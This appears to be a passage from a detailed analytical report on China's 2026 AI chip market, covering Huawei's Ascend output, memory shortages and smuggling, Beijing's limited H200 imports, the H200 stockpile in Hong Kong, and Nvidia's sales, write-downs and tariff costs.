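| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
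| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled |

About a third of the processors in the table (510,000) depend on foreign memory. Production of the 910C should largely end when the stockpile runs out, which may help explain why the chip had sold out by August. The 950PR uses cheaper memory, similar to the kind in phones and laptops. Huawei has not explained where or how it makes the memory for either 950 chip, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

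The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI assumed that excess sales at two Samsung distributors were smuggled memory and divided their value by a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged more, the same sales would represent less memory and therefore fewer processors.

Prices inside China have since risen far above that level. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a November report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks, which would cost $16,000 at the broker's price, or 43 percent of the roughly $37,000 Huawei was quoting for a card in September.

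According to the same report, Huawei asked some customers to find the memory themselves. It told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The Information's sources included smugglers and Huawei customers, but the publication could not establish the scale of the trade. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is right, a Huawei order can now depend on the buyer's grey-market contacts.

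### Huawei's output against the H200

The table adds up to Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5 million Ascend processors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that the press had already reported as Huawei's target, so the two figures are not fully independent.

An earlier plan was much smaller. In September 2025 Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That is enough for 800,000 processors at two dies each. The plan included 600,000 910Cs, which would have left enough dies for only 200,000 newer chips. Either Huawei greatly raised its planned 950PR output in the following months, or one of the reports was wrong.

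Epoch AI equates the 1.5 million processors to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so Huawei's output for the year equaled about 880,000 H200s on paper. The table compares this with the quantities of H200s that companies and governments had discussed.

| Supply | Chips | Computing power compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's estimated 2026 output | 1,500,000 | 100% |
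| H200 orders that Reuters reported in December 2025 | 2,000,000 | 227% |
| American approvals up to May, if all were H200s | 879,000 | 100% |
| Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 80% |
| China's conditional approvals of January | 400,000 | 45% |

Washington had therefore approved about as much computing power in six months as Huawei was likely to produce in a year. Huawei could not have replaced the two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered, even if it had sold them every chip it made.

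The comparison is similar for memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model generates answers. The 1.5 million Ascends can read about 3.9 million TB per second, as much as 800,000 H200s. Huawei's position is probably worse in practice, because its software uses a smaller share of the hardware's speed. The H200 figures also overstate what data centres in China could have received. James reported in August that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

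Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. At that rate, Nvidia takes about two weeks to produce as much computing power as Huawei does in a year.

### Large systems and their electricity bill

When Huawei links many slower processors into one machine, the network between them matters as much as the chips. Nvidia's standard system connects its 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 takes up 16 racks, with optical links between them.

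Huawei's CloudMatrix is almost twice as fast as the Nvidia system but draws nearly four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware. Each calculation therefore uses about twice as much electricity, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do roughly half as much computing with CloudMatrix as with the Nvidia system.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can connect up to 8,192 chips. On paper, a full system built from 950DTs would match about 4,100 H200s. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 of these systems.

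Systems of this size have a weakness that the headline speed does not show. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers:

- 64 chips form a rack.
- 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips.
- Eight pods form the full system.

Each chip can send 1 TB per second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V4 suit the system better than most models do, because they can spread their experts over many chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published measurements showing how fast distant chips can communicate.

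Training is more demanding. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. That attempt predates the 950 series. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released software that lets developers use the same programming interface for some calculations on Nvidia and Ascend chips, 虎嗅网 reported. The software reduces the work of adapting a model, but customers still have to tune and test the result.

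Huawei is also trying to reduce the network's power use, though this would not increase the supply of chips. For the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which connects up to 15,488 chips, it plans to replace 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of a new type. By Huawei's figures, this would save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 36 watts per chip in a full system.

### Deliveries after May

On 17 September David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wang did not name the customers or say how many chips each system contained. If every system had been a full CloudMatrix, they would contain about 384,000 910Cs in total, which is possible given Epoch AI's estimate of past production. Wang's figure covers all deliveries so far, so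 it doesn't show how many of the spring's orders Huawei had filled.

The newer chips were slower to arrive. Huawei announced in September that systems using its 950 chips were in large-scale commercial use. But Eric Xu, in remarks that 虎嗅网 described in October, said that few 950PRs had reached the market and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Xu's admission is more credible than the announcement because it was not in Huawei's interest, and it casts doubt on the target of 750,000 950PRs for the year.

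Xu also said Huawei was still testing its 950DT systems and expected to supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On that timetable, Huawei could ship only small numbers of 950DTs in the fourth quarter, when they were due, and most of the 320,000 units in Epoch AI's estimate would slip into 2027. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's 2026 output would fall from the equivalent of 880,000 H200s to about 720,000. The delay matters most for training, which the 950PR does poorly. The 950DT would also arrive close to its successor, the 960DT, which Wang scheduled for the first quarter of 2027.

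Huawei was keeping its chips mainly for China, but its cloud division planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). So some scarce processors were going into Huawei's own data centres while customers waited to buy them. An order that needed new wafers would take at least eight months, if JP Morgan's estimate still held.

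### Cambricon, Iluvatar and in-house chips

The shortage sent some business to smaller suppliers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave up some it had meant to use itself, one source told Reuters. In June the plan had been for at least 50,000, mainly to run the Doubao chatbot, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese news report.

Cambricon, ByteDance's second-largest domestic supplier, targeted 500,000 chips for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warned that the company would need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and SMIC wafers that Huawei also wanted. By September, Cambricon had not formally launched its next chip, which Reuters called the 690. The Chinese broker Guohai Securities wrote in August that the 690 had been in mass production since early 2026, with more than 700 TFLOPS at 16 bits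 and 196 GB of memory. That would make it about as fast as the 910C, with about 50% more memory.

Smaller chipmakers could not offer buyers a cheap way to avoid Huawei's price increases. Two sources told Reuters that Cambricon had raised the quoted price of the 690 by 20 to 30 percent in two months, and that Iluvatar and another rival, MetaX, had made similar increases. Cambricon did not directly deny the report, but said it had published no such information and told investors to rely on its official announcements.

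Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. If that share held in 2026, all its domestic rivals together would have made the equivalent of about 220,000 H200s. Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips would alone equal about 350,000 H200s if all of them were 690s. Either Cambricon planned to sell many weaker chips, or it expected to take a larger share of the market than Epoch AI's estimate implies.

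Alibaba and Baidu are increasing production of their own AI chips, and they compete with Huawei mainly for components. Epoch AI expects competition from these two companies, Cambricon and the start-up Biren to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Each processor that Alibaba makes for itself reduces the orders Huawei has to fill, but may also use memory that Huawei needs for its remaining orders.

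## The limited reopening from July 2026 and the chips held in Hong Kong

Huawei could not make enough chips in 2026 to meet demand, and in July Beijing began to let companies buy the H200. On 8 July, almost six months after the customs order against the chip, The Information cited two people with direct knowledge who said officials planned to let some of China's biggest AI companies buy a small number. The first deliveries followed within weeks, but by November far more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong than had entered the mainland.

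### The July permissions

Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. Officials were still deciding how many to allow, and the total might be less than 200,000.

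*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, cited a separate source for the plan and added that companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The Chinese government did not confirm the plan. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, said only that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of economic issues.

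A total of 200,000 H200s would be half the number Beijing had conditionally approved for three companies in January, and a tenth of the orders Reuters had reported in December. The Straits Times noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, all the H200s Beijing was considering for China would have about a fifth of that data centre's computing speed.

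The new procedure was still an improvement for buyers, who could now submit a number and a reason instead of guessing what "necessary" meant. Officials published no criteria, so companies could not know how officials would judge their reasons. A fixed total encourages companies to ask for more chips than they need, since each expects officials to cut its request.

Feng quoted analysts who called the change a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei's own training chip, the 950DT, was not due in volume until the end of the year or later, which supports this view.

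Some people in the Chinese chip industry also accepted the need for imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview cited by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research. His view carries some weight because the import restrictions were meant to help the industry his association represents.

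Competition with American AI developers was another reason for the change, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Chinese developers were trying to match models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet in July, when hardly any licensed H200s had arrived, the Chinese company Moonshot released K3, which came close to the best American models. Chinese developers could evidently still compete using the chips they already had or could rent. Officials were probably more worried about the next generation of models, which would need more computing power.

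### Nvidia for training, Chinese chips for inference

According to AsiaOne's summary of a July report by The Information, Beijing intended the H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference.

The chips' specifications do not explain this division. The H200 has about twice the 16-bit computing speed of Huawei's Ascend 950PR and three times its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters most when a model generates output, so on paper the H200's lead is larger for that task than for training.

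Software and reliability are better explanations. Faults do more damage in a long training run than in inference, and DeepSeek had already failed to complete such a run on Ascend. Goel, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips for inference but that most still relied on Nvidia for training.

The division between training models and running them also suits industrial policy. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so officials can examine their requests one by one. Many more companies run models, and they need more chips as they add users. Reserving that work for Chinese suppliers gives Huawei and its domestic rivals a large market. MERICS observed that smaller companies, which need less computing power, were already moving to domestic chips.

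It would also limit the damage from another American cut-off. With suitable software, a model can run on a different make of chip from the one it was trained on. Suppose ByteDance trains a new version of Doubao on H200s and runs it on Ascend chips. If Washington then stops exports, ByteDance can keep adding Ascend servers as its user base grows, although its next model may be late. If the whole service ran on H200s, ByteDance would have to change suppliers to expand it. Chinese officials have not publicly given this or any other reason.

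The policy's weakness is that an H200 can do both training and inference. A company that receives 10,000 chips for a training run may finish in two months and then want to use them to answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, since it is training that consists largely of inference. None of the press accounts describes how officials would check how companies used the chips. The small quantities may have been the main safeguard, since a company with so few H200s would have little capacity to spare for inference.

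Large companies were also still trying to buy other Nvidia chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with American export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne, almost three times the AI chip revenue that Huawei expected for the year. As with the H200, such orders do not always lead to imports, but the size of this one suggests that the companies were far from ready to rely on Chinese chips alone.

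### The August deliveries

On 18 August the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary, said a few other Chinese technology companies could expect similar shipments soon. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* called the deliveries the first meaningful movement of the chips into the mainland since Trump approved their export.

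The 20,000 chips amounted to one percent of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. For training a single model, though, 10,000 H200s are useful. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token. Training a model of that kind on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, would take:

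6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion = 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations

At 16 bits, 10,000 H200s can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the software achieves 40 percent of that speed, the run takes about 26 days. A developer needs much more computing power than this, because researchers run many experiments before the final training run and some runs fail. A delivery of 10,000 chips could therefore support one major project but would not meet all of ByteDance's training needs.

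The deliveries were also small compared with what Washington allowed. The Financial Times put the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, not the 75,000 reported earlier. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* noted that no source had documented a change in the limit. By either figure, ByteDance and Tencent had received less than a seventh of their allowance. Beijing wanted them to keep most of the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers.

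Suppliers seem to have expected more approvals. In the week before the Financial Times report, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could again order products containing the H200, according to Goel. Each purchase still needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission.

By early November more companies had received chips, but the amount per company had not grown. One person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months, AsiaOne reported. ByteDance and Tencent had already received that amount by August, which suggests that neither got a sizeable second delivery. If "several" meant five companies, the total was about 50,000 chips, a quarter of the 200,000 that officials had considered in July. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' questions.

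### Hong Kong's border and its power supply

Hong Kong has its own customs border, so moving chips from there to Shenzhen counts as an import. Chinese regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. The American licences also allowed this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarised the Financial Times report.

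Hong Kong was a natural place to hold the chips. The Next Web noted that more than half of China's chip imports already pass through the city, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026. Engineers on the mainland can also use computers there remotely. This is fairly easy for training because the data has to cross the border only once. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each, takes up 120 TB, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over a day.

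It is less clear how keeping the chips in Hong Kong would help Huawei. An H200 that trains a model for ByteDance there reduces the company's need for other chips as much as one in Shanghai would. The restriction protects domestic chipmakers mainly if companies cannot use many H200s in Hong Kong, which is currently the case.

Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity, according to Tom's Hardware figures cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Each H200 draws up to 700 watts. An eight-chip server also contains general-purpose processors, network cards and fans, so the table uses an assumed 10 kilowatts per server, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The last row uses the stock of 600,000 chips that Reuters reported in November.

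| Quantity of H200s | Chips | Power needed | Share of Hong Kong's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery like those of August | 10,000 | 12.5 MW | 2% |
| The rest of one company's allowance, if it is 100,000 | 90,000 | 112.5 MW | 19% |
| The stock reported in November | 600,000 | 750 MW | 129% |

These figures leave out cooling, and other customers already occupy much of the capacity. If a tenth of the capacity were free, Hong Kong could run about 46,000 H200s, half of what a single company would have left from an allowance of 100,000. The Jerusalem Post reported that building more data centres would not solve the problem quickly, because the electricity shortage also slows expansion.

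One person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that "everyone needs the chips" but has trouble using them in Hong Kong, according to TechRepublic. The person hoped that Beijing would gradually loosen its control. Until it did, a company that shipped its whole allowance to Hong Kong risked paying for chips that it could not run there or bring to the mainland.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

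On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter gave the previously unreported figure. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes, Reuters' sources said. The industry ministry, the planning commission and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters, AsiaOne reported.

The 600,000 H200s are worth $16.2 billion at $27,000 each. Their combined rated computing power is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. The H200s sat unused in Hong Kong while Chinese companies paid rising prices for scarce Ascend chips.

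Most of the chips probably arrived after the middle of July. Kessler testified on 14 July that there had been "very few" shipments, and according to The Next Web this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. If both Kessler and Reuters' sources were right, companies moved about 600,000 chips to Hong Kong in less than four months. They may have expected the July permissions to lead to larger ones.

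#### Who owned them

Reuters did not say who owned the chips. They could have belonged to Nvidia, to distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, or to Chinese customers who had paid for them but could not bring them into mainland China.

The available figures suggest that Nvidia or its distributors own most of the stock. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. It did not say where they were, but many may have ended up among the 600,000. Nvidia's sales also look too small for customers to have bought all 600,000. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for only about 89,000 H200s at the quoted price. Some of those had already gone to the mainland.

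This inference is uncertain. Nvidia may have charged less than $27,000, and customers may have paid deposits on chips that the company had not yet counted as sold. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and could be wrong.

Whoever owned the chips had a lot of money tied up in them. If all 600,000 came through the United States under the January rule, the non-refundable American duty would have been about $4 billion.

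#### Their fate after the November halt

Ownership of the chips in Hong Kong became more important on 17 November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. A Chinese company that already owned H200s there might still be able to import them if Beijing agreed. Chips Nvidia owned would presumably stay in Hong Kong or go to customers in other countries.

Nvidia did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Reuters repeated the figure of 600,000 in its story on the announcement the next day but did not report what would happen to the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By early December the press had reported nothing further about them.

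### Prices on the unofficial market

Companies that could not get approval or did not want to wait for it could turn to intermediaries. Three people told Reuters in November that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland this way, but none gave a number.

Prices on this unofficial market rose steeply during the year. In December 2025, a module of eight H200s sold there for about a sixth more than the expected official price. After customs began holding chips at the border, resellers valued complete eight-chip servers at 50 percent more than the official Chinese list price, according to *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* in Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post. By the end of October, a seller was offering such a server in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, one person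 told Reuters.

That last figure is an asking price from a single source, and the increase has several possible causes. Beijing's rationing kept authorised supply low while demand for computing power was growing quickly. The soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory would also have raised server prices even without Chinese restrictions. A price for the same server in Singapore or Japan would help to separate these causes, but Reuters did not give one. The best evidence that rationing mattered is the stock in Hong Kong, which was enough to fill 75,000 eight-chip servers. Sellers would have struggled to keep asking 6 million yuan if Beijing had let all those chips into the mainland.

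Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China even if Beijing approves the imports, cost even more. The same person said that sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for one. If it contained eight B200s, the buyer would pay almost 50% more per unit of computing speed than for an H200 server. The premium shows how much some Chinese buyers wanted the newer chips.

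### A purchase by a university with military ties

On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an recorded on its website the purchase of two H200s on the Chinese market for 874,700 yuan. Reuters found the record and reported it on 11 November, in a story AsiaOne carried as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

The university does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019. As a result, the department now refuses most licences to supply the university with controlled technology. The January rule on the H200 did not change this.

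The university bought the two H200s from a Chinese supplier for its management school. Two H200s cannot train a large model, and a management school is unlikely to do weapons research. The purchase matters mainly because it shows that a blacklisted institution could buy the chip openly enough to publish the price.

It had also rented much more computing power than it bought. In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s apiece. The work included fine-tuning AI models, or training them further for a particular task. In 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, Reuters found other universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting services that use them. Several had close links to China's defence industry or military research.

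The records contain little information about where the chips came from. The two that the university bought in October could have come from a licensed shipment or another source. The rental contracts date from January, months before the first licensed H200s arrived, so the rented servers must have contained chips that reached China outside the licensing system, unless the servers were in another country.

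If each of the rental contracts covered one server, the university was paying about 7,900 yuan a month per chip in January. In October it bought its own chips for about 437,000 yuan each, equal to 55 months' rent at the January rate. That is a poor deal for a chip already two generations old, unless rents had also risen sharply since January.

The American blacklist, rather than Beijing's rationing, forced the university onto the unofficial market, and it would still have applied if China had let in every H200 in Hong Kong. Beijing might well have approved the purchase, since Chinese officials had considered exempting university research from the restrictions in January. The rationing probably did make the university's chips more expensive.

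## How Nvidia responded, from new production to the end of H200 shipments

Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February 2026, according to The American Bazaar, citing Reuters. China's customs order in January disrupted that schedule. Nvidia then shipped only a small share of the H200s Washington had licensed, and it stopped shipping them in November.

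### Plans for the first shipments

Nvidia planned to fill the first orders from stock with 5,000 to 10,000 modules of eight chips each. These 40,000 to 80,000 H200s would have been worth between $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion at the quoted price of $27,000 per chip. Even the larger shipment would have used only about a ninth of the 700,000 chips in Nvidia's inventory.

Nvidia had reportedly received orders for two million chips, about 1.3 million more than it had. It told clients it would add production capacity and start taking orders for it in the second quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a packaged processor, so a company that ordered in April could not have expected its chips much before the second half of the year.

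Reuters' sources said in January that Nvidia required full payment in advance for H200s, with no refunds. Under those terms, the customer rather than Nvidia would have lost the money if Beijing refused a shipment. Nvidia had recently taken a similar loss itself, a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when Washington restricted the H20. It denied taking payment for undelivered H200s.

### A much smaller write-down than for the H20

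Nvidia had already learned from the H20 that an American licence might bring in very little. Washington began licensing that chip in August 2025, but by late February 2026 Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the licences. In the last quarter before the licence requirement, it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, about a tenth of its revenue at the time. Nvidia also disclosed in its February report that it had not yet earned anything from the H200.

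Nvidia took the charge for the H200 in the first half of its fiscal year, between late January and late July. In its quarterly report of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) put it at $0.4 billion, for "excess inventory and purchase obligations". A company takes such a charge when it no longer expects to recover what it paid for inventory, or when it has promised to buy parts it no longer needs. Nvidia probably took the charge in the spring, when Chinese imports were at a standstill, because it made its first licensed shipments only afterwards.

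The charge was less than a tenth of the one for the H20, although Nvidia held a large stock of H200s. Nvidia does not publish the cost of an H200, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75 percent. If the same margin applied to an H200 sold for $27,000, the chip would cost about $6,750 to make. A charge of $0.4 billion would then fully write off about 59,000 chips, or 8 percent of the stock.

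Nvidia evidently expected to sell most of the rest. It had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, whereas any data centre can use H200s. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts implied 100 percent growth in the next fiscal year. Nvidia planned for about 70 percent because it could not get enough supply.

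That shortage also made it easier for Nvidia to abandon extra H200 production for China. Some parts makers had already paused work on it in January. Nvidia could probably redirect much of the factory capacity and memory it had wanted for those chips to newer products, which were in greater demand. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, even as it wrote down H200 inventory.

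### Who paid the 25 percent tariff

Nvidia disclosed in August that it had been paying the whole US duty on licensed H200s and did not expect to pass any of it on to customers. The duty, which Trump had presented as the price of selling to China, therefore came out of Nvidia's profit.

Nvidia counts tariffs as part of the cost of its products. If US customs values a chip at its full sale price, and the chip costs $6,750 to make, the gross profit is:

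$27,000 − $6,750 − $6,750 = $13,500

This is a margin of 50 percent instead of 75 percent. The actual margin could be higher if Nvidia declares a lower customs value, or lower if the older chip was already less profitable. Kress told analysts on the August call that current Hopper shipments were reducing the company's overall gross margin.

Nvidia could not charge more, which is odd because resellers in China were asking far more than the official price for H200 servers. Nvidia may have agreed on prices with its customers before the tariff took effect. Chinese companies, or the officials who approved their purchases, may also have objected to paying a tax to the American government.

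The sales were still profitable at a lower margin, particularly for chips that Nvidia had already made, but the lower margin weakened the case for producing more. Because supply was short everywhere, Nvidia would probably have earned more by using the same wafers and memory in chips for American cloud companies.

### Sales and forecasts, quarter by quarter

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026. The table uses calendar dates. "Licensed sales" are Nvidia's sales of H200s and other Hopper data-centre products to China under American licences. The last column gives the revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres that Nvidia assumed in its forecast.

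| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Licensed sales to China | Forecast for next quarter | Assumed from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | No H200s | $78.0 billion | Nothing |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | None reported | $91.0 billion | Nothing |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Under $0.9 billion | $108.0 billion | Nothing |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $130.0 billion | Nothing |

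Nvidia said only that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the July quarter. At $27,000 each, that is at most 33,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had called the shipments "trivial" on 14 July, twelve days before the quarter ended, and many of the chips may therefore have shipped after that.

In February Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. It made the same assumption in May, before any H200 had reached a Chinese buyer, and again in August, although it was shipping the chips by then. Kress attributed the decision to "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty".

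Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to October after forecasting none, so a zero in the forecast did not mean that it had stopped selling. These sales accounted for almost a third of the amount by which revenue beat the forecast. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported the missing Chinese revenue together with the November halt, but only the halt was new.

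The sales were small for Nvidia, which took in $2.4 billion every two days. They made up about 2 percent of data-centre revenue, and losing them did not threaten the company's growth. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion for the quarter to January 2027, including nothing from China, which was $14 billion more than it had just reported, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

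Licensed H200 sales in the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, or about 122,000 chips. That is 14 percent of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May. In August, Nvidia still wrote that its licences covered "small amounts" of H200s, a phrase it had used in February about its first licence. The four Chinese buyers that the House committee highlighted had approvals for 272,000 chips, worth $7.3 billion at the quoted price. Some of those may have been AMD chips, but Nvidia's share seems unlikely to have been small. The company may have kept the old wording.

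### Huang's case for staying in China

Jensen Huang spent months lobbying for the H200 before Washington eased its policy in January, according to AsiaOne. He travelled to China that month and joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Nvidia made its formal case for these efforts in its August report to investors, writing that, beyond lost sales, being shut out of China had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide".

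Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips write software for Huawei's instead, which helps Huawei improve its chips. Huawei could eventually offer customers in other countries a chip that has mature software and that many programmers already know how to use.

Open models could speed this up. Chinese companies release some of the most popular open models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia warned in August that demand for its products could fall if developers and companies ran open models mainly on competitors' hardware. It also warned that regulations restricting its support for Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could harm its business.

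So far there is little sign of this happening outside China. On the August call, Huang told analysts that "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA", which he attributed to the number of Nvidia chips already in use around the world. Five of the eight open models that Kress named as running on Nvidia hardware were Chinese. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year with almost no contribution from China. Huawei could not meet demand at home and planned hardly any exports.

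Huang's supporters could reply that the damage will take years to appear, and Nvidia does describe it as a long-term risk. Nvidia fears changes like DeepSeek's decision to give Huawei early access to its V4 model. But selling a limited number of H200s might not prevent them, because Beijing wanted companies to train models on Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese ones. Chinese developers would then still have to write software for Huawei's chips, and domestic suppliers would still get the inference business, where demand was growing fastest. Huang's argument is much stronger for open access to the Chinese market, which neither government was offering.

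#### The claim of a zero share

In 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had shrunk to zero. He was referring only to AI chips, and Nvidia continued to sell gaming and workstation products in China. Reuters reported that he was responding to Beijing's block on the H20, so his statement was not about the H200.

The statement was still roughly accurate in the first half of 2026, and in August Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data-centre computing. By the autumn, the statement no longer matched Nvidia's sales. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, not much more than the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips between late July and late October. Nvidia's share was clearly above zero, though the two companies were not necessarily close in the mainland market, because Huawei expected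 to earn more than its quarterly average in the second half of the year and some of Nvidia's chips may have stayed in Hong Kong.

#### Pressure from both governments

Nvidia wrote in August that it could not create a competitive data-centre product for wide sale in China that both the US and Chinese governments would accept. It gave two examples of how satisfying one government, or even talk of new rules, had caused it problems with the other.

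The first concerns Mellanox, a networking equipment maker that Nvidia bought with China's conditional approval. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated those conditions by treating Chinese customers unfairly, including by offering them degraded products. American export controls required Nvidia to do so. If the finding becomes final, Nvidia could face fines or restrictions on its Chinese business.

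Members of Congress had proposed requiring AI chips to have features that could reveal their location or disable them, though none of the proposals had become law. According to Nvidia, China's government then publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. If Nvidia's account is right, American politicians seeking tighter control over exported chips gave Beijing an argument for keeping those chips out.

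Nvidia also objected to the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill. The company, which has an interest in opposing the law, said it could let private American parties review and overturn the administration's licensing decisions. Chinese buyers would have had even less reason to rely on a licence that a third party could challenge.

### Three million workstation cards

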